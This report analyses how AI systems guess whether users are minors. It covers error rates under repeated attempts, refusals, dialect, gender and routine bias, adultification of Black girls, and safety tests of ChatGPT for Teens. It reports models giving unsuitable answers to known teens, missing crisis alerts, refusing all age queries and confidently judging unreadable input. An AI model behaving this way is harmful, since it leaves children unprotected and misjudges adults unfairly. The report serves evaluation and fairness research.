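Repeated attempts can greatly raise a child's chance of passing as over 13. In one part of the speech study, Gemini judged the speech of the 28 younger children three times under each of nine acoustic conditions, such as classroom or coffee-shop noise. It placed a child over 13 in 6.1% of responses, but 19 of the 28 children (67.9%) passed at least once in their 27 queries.

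If each query had an independent chance p of error, the share of children passing at least once in n queries would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors were independent, a 6.1% error rate per response would give an 82% chance of at least one error in 27 queries. The measured share is lower because, as with photographs, the errors were not independent. It is still more than ten times the rate for a single response, and it is the relevant figure if a service lets a child try again until one attempt succeeds.

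If a service instead went by the majority of the responses, none of the 28 children would have passed with Gemini, and one would have passed with Nemotron. Majority voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not a consistent misjudgment of the same child. On the six-second classroom clips, the models judged between 12% and 38% of the children to be over 13 in most of their responses.

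Repeated checks can also work against adults. Suppose a service reassesses an account 27 times and applies the teen settings after any single result of "minor". If each check has an independent 5% chance of misflagging an adult, 75% of adults would get the teen settings at some point. A service that keeps updating its prediction therefore needs a rule for combining the results, and its error rate for one check is a poor guide to what happens to an account over a year.

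### Refusals and other non-answers

Sometimes a model gives no usable answer, but the service still has to choose settings for the user. In the speech study, Stewart and colleagues made 750 attempts to get an answer from GPT-4o to the over-13 question on six-second clips. They got 259 usable answers, of which 110 wrongly placed the child over 13. The other 491 attempts ended in refusals, technical errors or unclear replies. The error rate depends on how one counts those 491:

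- leaving them out: 110 / 259 = 42.5%
- treating them as "child": 110 / 750 = 14.7%
- treating them as "adult": (110 + 491) / 750 = 80.1%

The model's answers are the same in all three cases. The lowest rate, which looks safest, comes from treating most speakers as children regardless of how they sound. If the model failed to answer equally often for adults, this policy would wrongly flag at least 65% of them as children.

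GPT-4o's successor, gpt-audio, refused to answer the over-13 question on all 924 attempts. Its error rate is therefore 0% under one policy and 100% under the other, and neither figure measures its ability to recognise a child.

Non-answers could also create inequality between groups for which the model is equally accurate when it does answer. Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of the minors it answers for in two groups, but gives no answer for 10% of one group and 30% of the other. If the service treats non-answers as adults, it misses 14.5% of minors in the first group and 33.5% in the second. If it treats them as children, it wrongly restricts a larger share of adults in the second group. Neither the dialogue study nor the speech study reports non-answers by group.

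Forcing a model to answer doesn't solve the problem. *GraphProfiler*'s instructions forbid "unknown" as an answer, even when there is no evidence. This suits a test of what an attacker might try, but it would hide uncertain cases from a service. Such cases can be hard to detect from the model's answers. In the speech study, a software bug at first sent Gemini unreadable text in place of the scripted recordings. Gemini still estimated ages for 70 of the 84 clips, with explanations that described mature adult voices. Its estimates averaged 36.8 years, while the children's average age was 7.4.

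## What dialect, gender and daily habits do to a guess made from language and use

No published study appears to have measured whether age guesses from writing are wrong more often for speakers of African American English or other dialects, or for people writing in a second language. Lee's experiment comes closest. Some models in it attributed a 17-year-old's formal answer to an adult, but its three texts differ in formality, not dialect.

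There are still good reasons to expect such errors. Dialect and teenage writing share many features, and language models judge people differently when they write in dialect. It is less clear whether the errors would mainly restrict adults or leave teenagers unprotected. The evidence on gender is also indirect, and there is almost none on people with unusual daily routines.

### Features that dialect shares with teenage writing

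African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. Its speakers may say "he be working" to mean he works regularly, leave out "is", or use two negatives, as in "ain't nobody". *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) found that tweets associated with African Americans follow these patterns, so the dialect is visible in writing. Not all African Americans speak AAE, and some people of other races do, so an error linked to the dialect would not affect all African Americans or only them.

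*Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) reviews research in which younger people used more slang and internet acronyms, stretched more words for emphasis, and wrote shorter words and sentences. A model that learned these patterns mainly from standard English could mistake "gon'" or "workin'" for teenage slang. It could also underestimate the age of adults who write short, simple sentences because English is their second language. Second-language writers who learned a formal textbook style might instead seem older than they are.

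Some non-standard forms are more common among teenagers. Sociolinguists call this pattern age-grading, in which people change how they speak as they grow older while the language around them stays much the same. Wagner (2012), in *Real-time evidence for age grad(ing) in late adolescence*, followed 13 young American women during and after their last years of high school and studied their choice between endings such as "working" and "workin'". The results support the view that adolescents use the non-standard form more than adults do. The dropped "g" is also a feature of African American English (AAE) at any age.

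The best evidence of this overlap in writing comes from Belgium. In *The Effects of Age, Gender and Region on Non-standard Linguistic Variation* (2016), Peersman, Daelemans and colleagues analysed 7,952 posts from the social network Netlog, each by a different person aged 13 to 49. They balanced the posts by age, sex and region, using four regions of Flanders, and classified every non-standard word as either chatspeak, such as abbreviations and typing errors, or regional dialect.

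Use of both chatspeak and regional words peaked at about age 15. Among users from Brabant, the chance that a word was chatspeak rather than standard Dutch rose from about 15% at age 13 to 19% at 15, then fell to 5% at 28. For regional words, the chance rose from 7% to 11%, then fell to about 1% by age 49. Users from West Flanders, where dialect has survived best, used more of both kinds than users from Brabant, and users from Limburg used fewer.

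Peersman and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how these regional differences could affect an age prediction, although they did not predict anyone's age. They measured each person's use of chatspeak in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that a word is chatspeak. They assumed that people of the same age, sex and region vary around their average along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.86. The average 15-year-old from Brabant scores about 1.49 higher than the average 28-year-old from Brabant. West Flemish users of any age score 0.12 higher than those from Brabant, and Limburg users score 0.11 lower.

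Suppose that a service had plenty of text from each user and treated anyone who used chatspeak at least as much as the average 15-year-old from Brabant as a minor:

| Region | 28-year-olds misflagged | 15-year-olds missed |
|---|---|---|
| West Flanders | 5.5% | 44% |
| Brabant | 4.1% | 50% |
| Limburg | 3.1% | 55% |

The service would misflag 28-year-olds from West Flanders about 1.8 times as often as those from Limburg, though it would protect more of West Flanders' teenagers. No real service would rely on a single measure this crude, but regional differences in chatspeak have a noticeable effect at a cut-off even though they are small compared with the difference between a 15-year-old and a 28-year-old.

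Separating the two kinds of word also takes knowledge of the dialect. One Netlog user wrote "wroem" for "waarom", the Dutch word for "why". The spelling shortens "woaroem", the Brabant pronunciation, though it looks like a careless abbreviation.

The use of AAE changes with age too. *Profiles of Change* (2020), a chapter in a book on African American language, describes children's speech at seven points from age 4 to ages 19 to 21. The density of dialect features typically fell during the first four years of school, rose between sixth and eighth grade, when most children are 11 to 14, and then fell again. Habitual "be" and the omission of "is" may follow a different pattern. A model could therefore use dialect as a clue to age among AAE speakers, but only by comparing them with one another. If it compared them with speakers of standard English, it might classify an AAE-speaking adult as a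 teenager.

### How language models judge people who write in dialect

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice with the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) adapted this method to language models. The models read text in African American English (AAE) or standard English and made predictions about its author, without any mention of race. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes a related finding about software that detects toxic language. The software associates features of AAE with toxicity and so suppresses more speech by Black authors.

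Current models still show strong dialect effects. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each written in both AAE and standard English with the same content. All 19 were less likely to say that an educated person had written the AAE version, with the share of "yes" answers averaging 68.8 percentage points lower than for standard English. The models also rated the AAE versions as angrier and less professional.

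These are judgments of education and tone, not age. A model could take a low education rating to mean that the writer is still at school, or equally that the writer is an adult who left school early. Törnberg also wrote the AAE versions by applying a list of dialect features to each text, so the gap may be larger or smaller in people's natural writing.

All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, but rated writers of AAE as much less hireable than writers of standard English. A company that tests its age classifier only by changing users' names could therefore miss a large dialect effect.

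*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used real writing. The researchers took 17,479 tweets in AAE, had a Gemini model translate them into standard English, and then had it translate them back into AAE. Six open-weight models labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral. Comparing the original with the standard version shows how often the label changes, but some changes could result from a poor translation. The researchers therefore calculated:

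agreement = P(AAE label = standard label, given AAE label = back-translated AAE label)

The comparison included a tweet only if native speakers of African American English had judged its back-translation natural. The share of tweets that received the same label in both dialects ranged from 87% for Gemma 3 to 53% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Gemma's lower figure is the more reliable measure of a dialect effect. When Gemma gave the same label to the AAE and standard versions, it almost always gave that label to the back-translation too. Llama did so only about 59% of the time. Some of Llama's 48% may therefore come from a tendency to change its answer when the wording changes, even within one dialect.

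The study shows that dialect can change a model's reading of a message whose meaning stays the same, but it measured sentiment, and a 13% change in sentiment labels can't be converted into a missed-minor rate. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" also produced the strongest preference for standard English in a separate test, so an age test that included only AAE vocabulary might miss the features that matter most.

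### Which way the errors could go

If a model treats dialect as a sign of youth, it will wrongly flag more adult AAE speakers as minors and miss fewer teenage ones. The features that dialect and teenage writing share support this possibility, as does one detail of Lee's experiment. The 45-year-old had written "whom are" in an answer about ice-hockey tickets. After DeepSeek V4 was given the writers' ages, its explanation was that it had taken a grammatical slip and enthusiasm for sport as signs of adolescence. This is weak evidence because a model's explanation of its mistake may not describe the actual cause. DeepSeek's explanations were the most self-critical in the study, but its answers were the least accurate.

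The opposite error is also plausible because of adultification, the tendency to treat Black children, especially girls, as older or less in need of protection than their peers. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, asked language models to rate girls of different races from 1 to 5 on traits such as "mature", "defiant" and "does not need protection". Every model except GPT-4o rated Black girls higher than white girls on these traits overall. The average difference was 0.62 points, but Black girls also scored 0.43 points higher on neutral comparison traits such as "kind", so more than two-thirds of the difference may reflect a general tendency to rate Black girls higher.

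Castleman and Korolova also had people judge pictures from four image generators. Black girls looked older than white girls in pictures from Meta's generator and Playground, but not in those from Stable Diffusion or FLUX. The researchers stated the girls' race in both experiments. A chatbot that sees only a teenager's messages would first have to associate her writing with Black people, and no one has tested whether that association raises its estimate of her age.

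A third possibility is that the model misses clues. For example, a teenager might mention a teacher or a curfew in a phrase that the model misinterprets. The effect would then depend on how the service handles uncertain cases. Zhang and colleagues' system defaults to "not a minor", which would leave more dialect-speaking teenagers unprotected, while OpenAI's safer default would restrict more dialect-speaking adults.

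To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need messages from teenagers and adults of known age, with each message in both a dialect and a standard version. If the dialect versions got lower age estimates in both groups, that would suggest the model associates dialect with youth. Higher estimates in both groups would suggest adultification. If the estimates rose for teenagers and fell for adults, the model would be less able to tell the two groups apart, and both would be worse off.

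The test has to record the age estimate itself, because the model's replies could change for another reason. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open-weight models refused fewer requests when the instructions were in African American English or Singaporean English. Their experiment did not involve the user's age.

The effect of second-language writing on age guesses would need a separate test. In Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the model tended to underestimate their ages. The study had no comparison group of native English speakers, so it doesn't show whether language contributed to the error.

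### Women and men

Published figures comparing how often text-based systems mistake girls and boys for adults are also hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues came close with an online game in which thousands of players guessed the age and sex of 200 Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 tweets each. The average guess for a user was 4.8 years from the true age. Players tended to overestimate the ages of young users and underestimate those of older ones.

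The game included 61 female and 60 male users under 20, so its data could have shown whether players overestimated the ages of one sex more than the other, but the paper reports age errors only for both sexes combined.

Women may seem younger in text, and men older. In the studies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, women used more pronouns, emoticons and expressions such as "lol", while men used more numbers, technology words and links. Pronouns and internet acronyms are also more common in young people's writing. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, describes signs that the features men use more also become more common with age, and warns that studies of age can mislead if they ignore gender.

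A classifier that relied on these features would mistake more women than men for teenagers, and more teenage boys than girls for adults. Software that estimates age from faces usually makes the opposite error and mistakes more girls than boys for adults. If both patterns held, a service that let users overturn a text-based guess with a selfie would wrongly let more girls than boys out of the teen settings.

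Peersman and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes in chatspeak or regional words in the Flemish posts, which is evidence against a large effect of gender. They cite earlier research on blogs, which found that teenage girls used more non-dictionary words than teenage boys, with no significant difference at older ages. That pattern would make girls easier to recognise as minors without making women look younger.

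A classifier can also learn a link between sex and age from unbalanced training data. Before Peersman and colleagues balanced the Netlog collection, 62% of its teenage users were female, compared with 39% of those in their twenties. Among users in these two age groups, about 90% of the females and 79% of the males were teenagers. A model trained on these accounts could learn to treat signs of female authorship as evidence of youth, even if women and girls wrote the same way. *Arap-Tweet* (2018), a collection of tweets from 1,100 Arabic-speaking users, has a similar imbalance, with more women in the youngest group and more men in the older ones.

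*Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) found that software guessed people's location from their tweets more accurately for men and for older people. This makes a gap between the sexes in age prediction more plausible, but does not show its size or direction.

### Writing that does not match expectations

Many people do not write the way others expect people of their sex to write. In Nguyen and colleagues' game, most players guessed the wrong sex for 16% of the Twitter users, and for 10.5% the computer was wrong as well. One user was a 16-year-old boy who wrote hearts and "loveyou" in his tweets, and 77% of the 181 players who saw them thought the author was female. He mostly talked with female friends on Twitter and may have adopted their style.

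*Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012) trained a classifier to predict gender from language. The people it misclassified had a smaller share of their own gender in their social networks than other users did.

Some children write in a style more typical of the other gender, and the effect on age guesses is untested. If classifiers associate female styles with youth, a boy who writes in a female style would be easier to recognise as a minor than most boys, and a girl who writes like the others in her mostly male gaming group would be easier to miss. Average error rates for girls and boys would hide both effects.

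Lee's results don't separate age from gender either. The three least accurate models attributed the 17-year-old boy's answer to the 28-year-old woman in 72 of 126 sessions and to the 45-year-old man in 34. Because each label combined an age with a gender, the models may have been responding to signs of an older writer, a female writer or both.

### Hours, routines and stages of life

OpenAI's age prediction draws on hours and patterns of use. No published study appears to have tested whether these signals are less accurate for some groups, and OpenAI has not explained which hours its model associates with minors. The likely effects on particular groups can therefore only be inferred.

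A model that learns the routines of typical teenagers and adults will have trouble estimating the age of people with other routines. A nurse on night shifts may use ChatGPT at four in the morning and sleep until mid-afternoon. Someone caring for a baby or a sick parent may use it in short bursts around the clock, and a disabled person may be online at times that depend on pain or treatment. Whether the model would classify these adults as minors depends on what it has learned about late-night and irregular use.

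Adult students are at more obvious risk of being mistaken for minors because much of their activity resembles that of schoolchildren. They ask for help with assignments, are busiest before exams and may use the service less during holidays. Teenagers who are not in school because they are ill, excluded, working or taught at home risk being mistaken for adults. If a model treats activity during school hours as a sign of adulthood, it will miss more of these teenagers, some of whom may particularly need the safeguards.

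Several signals can also have the same cause. Suppose that 10% of users are minors, and that homework questions, after-school activity and a drop in use during holidays are each three times as common among minors as among adults. If the signals were independent, a user with all three would have odds of being a minor of (1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or a 75% chance. If the signals always occurred together because being a student caused all three, they would count only once, and the odds would be (1/9) × 3 = 1/3, or a 25% chance. A model that treated them as independent would greatly overestimate the chance that an adult student was a minor. A well-trained classifier can learn that the signals overlap, but it needs enough adult students in its training data.

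These errors arise partly because age in years is only one kind of age. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish it from biological age (physical maturity) and social age, which depends on life events. *Major life events as drivers of perceived linguistic change across adulthood* likewise argues that years lived cannot fully explain how adults' language changes. A 30-year-old student and a 30-year-old parent with a mortgage may write about very different things.

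Social age can also make a minor look like an adult, which is the more dangerous error. A 17-year-old who has a baby, a full-time job or a husband will mention many things that a model associates with adults. *Computational Sociolinguistics* notes that the age people consider appropriate for events such as marriage often differs between women and men. Where girls marry younger than boys, a model that treats marriage as a sign of adulthood would mistake more underage girls than boys for adults.

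Replacing language with other signals would not necessarily remove the bias. *Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow* estimates age from the accounts people follow, partly because people adapt their language to the norms of their group. This avoids penalising dialect directly, but people's choices of musicians, sports teams and public figures also vary with culture and sex. The same paper describes research that estimated age from first names using US Social Security records, which would probably be less informative about people named outside the US.

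Even accurate information about someone's circumstances can make an age guess worse. When Lee correctly told the models that the three exam answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Describing them as answers to a written survey had no such effect. The college label changed how Claude matched the same answers to people. It could not simply have made every writer seem older, because the models had to use each of the three ages once.

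## What a model does differently when it takes a user for a minor

Chatbots answer children's questions much better when they are told that a child is asking. In tests of 13 language models, the answers averaged 3.0 out of 5 with no sign of the user's age and 4.6 when the models were told that the user was 7 to 11. The difference shows roughly how much worse the answers are when a model doesn't recognise a child, although the effect is probably smaller for teenagers. Recognising a teenager doesn't guarantee good protection, because some of the safeguards that ChatGPT switches on for teenagers failed in testing. A model that treats Black girls as more grown-up than white girls could also give Black girls less protection, even when it has their correct age.

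### The same questions with and without an age

These scores come from *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, which asked the models each question with no age cue, an implied child or a stated age. Its 500 questions cover ten topics, including bullying, self-harm, online privacy and schoolwork. One question is whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy, and the implied-child version adds that a school friend's drawing looked funny.

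Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five aspects. These are the averages across the 13 models:

| Aspect of the answer | No cue | Implied child | Stated age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids harmful content | 3.89 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Suits the child's stage of development | 2.30 | 3.52 | 4.69 |
| Gives emotional support | 2.82 | 4.03 | 4.76 |
| Gives moral guidance | 3.11 | 3.90 | 4.58 |
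| Sets limits and points to a safe adult | 2.70 | 3.56 | 4.47 |
| Overall | 2.96 | 3.85 | 4.63 |

Stating the child's age raised the score for avoiding harmful content by 0.8 points and the score for suiting the child's development by 2.4 points. When the model mistakes a child for an adult, the child therefore loses more in clear explanations and advice to see a trusted adult than in protection from harmful material.

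The judge scored every answer on how well it suited a child, so an answer suitable for an adult could score badly. That is the right standard for a minor the model fails to identify, but the researchers did not calibrate the scores against experts' ratings. The children in the benchmark are also younger than ChatGPT's minimum age of 13. A 16-year-old can follow most explanations written for adults, so the biggest gain in the table would probably be smaller for teenagers.

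Clues in the conversation can partly make up for the loss of the teen settings, but how much depends on the model. Hints that the user was a child raised Gemma 4 31B's score by 1.32 points but Llama 3.2 3B's by only 0.24. If a model misses such clues more often in some dialects, teenagers who write in those dialects could lose this partial protection too.

With no age cue, the models also did worse on questions in Urdu than in English, averaging 2.69 compared with 2.96. DeepSeek V4 Flash did almost equally well in both languages, but Llama 3.2 3B fell from 2.79 in English to 1.27 in Urdu. A child whom a chatbot doesn't recognize as a minor can therefore get worse answers in Urdu than in English, depending on the chatbot.

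A second benchmark, KORA, supports the main finding. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports that all 32 models did better when told they were talking to a child of a specific age, by an average of 26 points. The gains by topic included 27 points for physical and legal safety, 14 for psychological and emotional safety and 8 for bias. Three of the five topic gains that Herlin lists are well below 26 and none is above 27, so it is unclear how the average was calculated, and the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

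### Unsuitable answers to known teenagers

In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) tested whether models take a user's age into account when answering harmless-looking requests. They told six models that the user was a teen and gave them 118 requests. Of these, 43 involved an obvious risk, such as buying an e-cigarette, and 75 asked for film or television recommendations. A judge model then decided whether each answer was suitable for a teen.

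All six models gave unsuitable answers more often to the film and television requests than to the risky requests. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to the risky requests but gave them to 80% of the film and television requests, often by recommending titles rated R or TV-MA, the American ratings for more adult material. The gap between the two kinds of request was 54 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 48 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest gap, 15 points, which could be due to chance.

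The models seem to react more to alarming words than to the user's age. When Misra and colleagues replaced an ordinary adjective with "explicit" or "naughty", so that a user asked for "an explicit movie", five of the six models gave fewer unsuitable answers, mainly because they refused more often. Qwen3.5-27B's rate of unsuitable answers fell by 57 points, while the rate for Gemini, the sixth model, rose by about as much.

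In two of the models, Misra and colleagues also copied the internal activity produced by the alarming word into the harmless version of the request, and vice versa. This changed how often the answers were unsuitable, but only when done in the early layers, which mainly process the meaning of individual words. The result fits the idea that the word itself triggers the caution.

The 80% figure should not be taken too literally, for two reasons. Asking for an explicit film is different from asking for a popular one, so some of the added caution was appropriate. "Teen" also includes 17-year-olds, who can see R-rated films in American cinemas without a parent. But the gap between risky words and harmless ones also appeared in a smaller Qwen model when the stated age was 13, so the vagueness of "teen" does not explain all of it.

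Models also do worse as conversations get longer. In the benchmark for 7- to 11-year-olds, a language model played a child who asked five questions in a row. Stating the child's age improved the answers, but their quality fell about as fast as when the age was unknown. The decline came mostly from vague refusals and less emotional support, and it was worst in the weaker models.

Companies can also use separate moderation software to check conversations for harm, but general-purpose tools may miss risks specific to young people. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several of these tools on real and synthetic conversations between young people and chatbots. The tools' F1 scores ranged from 0.09 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.73 for Aegis. A model that Yu and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.88. The general-purpose tools scored low partly because the benchmark includes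 problems they were not designed to detect, such as emotional over-reliance.

### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after. Most of the test accounts gave an age between 13 and 17, so these tests show how ChatGPT protects users when it has their age group right. In its October report, the Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

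Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused all requests for romantic or sexual role play before and after the launch. It generally did not provide self-harm methods or restrictive eating plans, and clinicians judged much of its mental-health advice sound.

It was less reliable at directing teenagers to help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The Institute gave these prompts to accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

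| Share of answers that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six answers and could easily be due to chance. Hotline referrals fell more, but the change varied by topic. On depression, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while on substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. On suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most, it fell from 88% to 77%. The new answers were about half as long but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade one.

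The safeguards for schoolwork were easy to avoid. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT showed a homework reminder in 91% of runs but then completed the assignment every time, up from about 80% before the launch. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study Mode, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting a prefix from the message.

Parental alerts failed more seriously. Testers posing as teenagers in crisis used more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent to talk openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour at a time. None of those parent accounts received an alert. The Institute's broader tests produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

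Accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds got much the same treatment, so a 13-year-old whom the system correctly identifies as a minor may still get answers better suited to someone several years older.

The tests cannot show how much of the change was due to the teen version, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. They also compare teen accounts before and after the launch rather than teen accounts with adult ones. To measure what a minor mistaken for an adult loses on ChatGPT, testers would need to send the same prompts to both kinds of account in the same period.

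Like ChatGPT, Google's AI search has failed to provide protection even when a user's age was known. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) describes more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds. Google's AI search features failed all five tests for severe harms, and one feature, AI Mode, completed the homework researchers gave it.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputes the findings. It told Axios that much of the alert testing took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). That is a reasonable objection to the tests on new accounts, but the Youth AI Safety Institute replied that OpenAI had put the delay at about three hours and that some of the accounts had been linked for longer. The institute did not say how many, so it is hard to tell how much of the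 result the delay explains.

OpenAI also said its own, larger dataset shows an increase in hotline information for under-18 users during the test period. Fried gives no figures for that increase. The increase could be consistent with the Institute's results if it came from topics such as substance use, but outsiders would need the data to check. As for Study Hours, OpenAI says it deliberately lets teenagers leave Study Mode.

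OpenAI's strongest point is that an age prediction can take up to two weeks. The Institute tested adult-registered accounts with about 1,000 prompts over seven days, and ChatGPT moved none of them to the teen version, but the test may have ended too early. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), who writes from inside the Institute, argues that seven days is already a long time for a child to go without the teen safeguards. The test doesn't show that the system would never have recognised these users, but a two-week wait gives teenagers weaker protection until it does, though OpenAI says that users get some extra content protections in the meantime.

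Both sides have an interest in the result. OpenAI sells the product, and the Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The Institute says it has complete editorial independence.

### What weak safeguards do to the gap between groups

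The harm from a missed minor depends on how much better the teen version is than the adult one. Let m be a group's missed-minor rate, d the share of unsuitable answers that its teenagers get in the adult version, and t the share in the teen version. The share of unsuitable answers across the whole group is then:

m × d + (1 − m) × t

Suppose the system mistakes 8% of teenagers in group A and 28% in group B for adults, and half of the answers in the adult version are unsuitable for teenagers. If 10% of the answers in the teen version are unsuitable, then 13.2% of the answers group A receives are unsuitable, compared with 21.2% for group B, a gap of 8 percentage points. If 40% of the answers in the teen version are unsuitable, the figures are 40.8% and 42.8%, a gap of 2 points.

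Weak safeguards therefore narrow the gap between the groups by leaving almost everyone badly protected. If OpenAI improves the teen version without improving its age prediction, teenagers in both groups benefit, but the gap grows.

This calculation assumes that the teen version works equally well for every group. Suppose instead that the system misses 10% of teenagers in both groups, but the teen version gives unsuitable answers 10% of the time in one group and 20% in the other. The groups' overall rates of unsuitable answers then differ by 9 points, even though the system predicts age equally well for both. Adultification could produce this kind of inequality.

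### Adultification in people

Research on adultification usually starts from two American studies. One is *The Essence of Innocence* (2014), in which the psychologist Phillip Goff and colleagues asked college students how innocent children of different ages were. From the age of 10, the students rated Black children as less innocent than other children of the same age. In a second experiment, students saw photographs of boys described as crime suspects. When the crime was a felony, the students overestimated the Black boys' ages by about four and a half years on average.

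*Girlhood Interrupted*, a 2017 report from Georgetown University's law school, surveyed 325 adults, asking each about either Black girls or white girls. Those asked about Black girls rated them as more independent, more knowledgeable about sex and less in need of protection and comfort. The differences were largest for girls aged 5 to 14.

Goff and colleagues' second experiment measured errors in estimating age, which could also enter face-estimation software if developers train it on people's guesses. The Georgetown survey told respondents the girls' age range, and they still saw Black girls as needing less protection. However, it asked about girls in general, and people may judge an individual girl differently. The four-and-a-half-year error is specific to boys described as suspected felons, so it is not an estimate of how much people misjudge Black children's ages in ordinary life.

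### Adultification in language and image models

Castleman and Korolova tested whether models treat Black girls as more grown-up when making decisions, as well as in the ratings described earlier. They asked four language models to invent profiles of two girls, one with a name common among Black girls and women, such as Latasha, and one with a name common among white girls and women, such as Erin. The model then had to assign each girl one of two outcomes, such as suspension or detention. Each model received 240 of these prompts for each of four decisions.

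The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models gave the first outcome to the Black girl than to the white girl. A difference of 16 points means the Black girl received it in 58% of pairs and the white girl in 42%.

| Decision | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty or wrongly accused | 0 | −5 | −3 | 8 |
| Suspension or detention | 16 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
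| Kissed or held hands on a date | 14 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| Test for sexually transmitted infections or no test | 20 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The differences are unlikely to be due to chance for GPT-4o on the last three decisions, Llama 3.1 70B on school punishment and dating, and Llama 3.1 8B on school punishment. No model showed a clear bias about guilt. The differences for Latina girls were mostly smaller, and no model was significantly more likely to choose the harsher punishment or the more adult outcome on a date for Asian girls than for white girls.

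Unlike the other three models, GPT-4o scored Black girls lower than white girls in direct ratings of traits linked to adultification. Yet it had the largest bias of the four in three of the decisions. An audit that used only direct ratings would have missed this bias.

These decisions don't prove that the models would treat two girls of the same age differently, because the models also made up the girls' ages. In the one profile pair the paper prints in full, Latasha is 17 and Erin is 16.

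The test of image generators is better evidence on this point because every request stated the girl's age. Castleman and Korolova asked for pictures of Black and white girls aged 10, 14 and 18, and 192 people then estimated the girls' ages. In pictures from Meta's generator, Black girls looked older than white girls of the same stated age, by 1.2 years at 14 and 2.2 years at 18. In Playground's pictures, the difference at 18 was 3.5 years. Both generators also dressed Black girls in more revealing clothes.

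The other two generators showed no consistent pattern. Stable Diffusion made Black girls look 1.2 years younger than white girls at age 10 but 2.5 years older at 18, and FLUX showed no statistically clear difference at any age. Adultification is therefore avoidable, even in a model trained on pictures from a society where people have this bias.

Meta's generator also refused sexualised requests less often when they specified a Black girl. If the difference is real, it would be a direct failure of protection, but there were few attempts and it could be due to chance.

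Castleman and Korolova ran their experiments between November 2024 and April 2025, so the results do not describe the models chatbots use now. Newer models may have improved, but greater capability alone is not a reason to expect it, because in both model families the larger or newer model showed more bias in its decisions than the smaller or older one.

Neither the experiments on adultification nor the tests of ChatGPT for Teens show whether a chatbot gives Black teenagers less protection. In the adultification experiments, the models judged girls described by someone else. The Institute's fairness rating for ChatGPT is based on uneven referrals between mental-health conditions and weaker features for teenagers without a linked parent, not on race or dialect.

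In a direct test, testers would send the same message about a crisis from several accounts registered to 15-year-olds, changing only the user's name or dialect. They could count how often ChatGPT names a hotline, suggests talking to a trusted adult or alerts a parent. Because every account would have the teen settings, a difference in these counts could not come from a wrong guess about age.

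## Adults taken for minors, and who can correct the mistake

An adult whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a minor can usually get the adult version back by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, the company that checks ages for OpenAI. This may take a few minutes for someone who has a phone and a valid ID and is willing to share a selfie or the ID. The mistake can last much longer for adults whose age the software underestimates from a selfie, who have no ID, or who don't want to send one. If a group has many such people and a high rate of misclassification, its members are more likely to lose the adult version and less likely to get it back.

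### From the notice to the adult version

Suppose OpenAI moves a 20-year-old student's account into ChatGPT for Teens after a term of questions about coursework. She gets an email and a prompt to verify her age, which takes her to Persona. According to OpenAI, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. The ID must be valid and show her full name, date of birth and photograph, and Persona checks that the photograph matches her selfie. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen settings and stops running age prediction on her account, which should prevent the same mistake from recurring.

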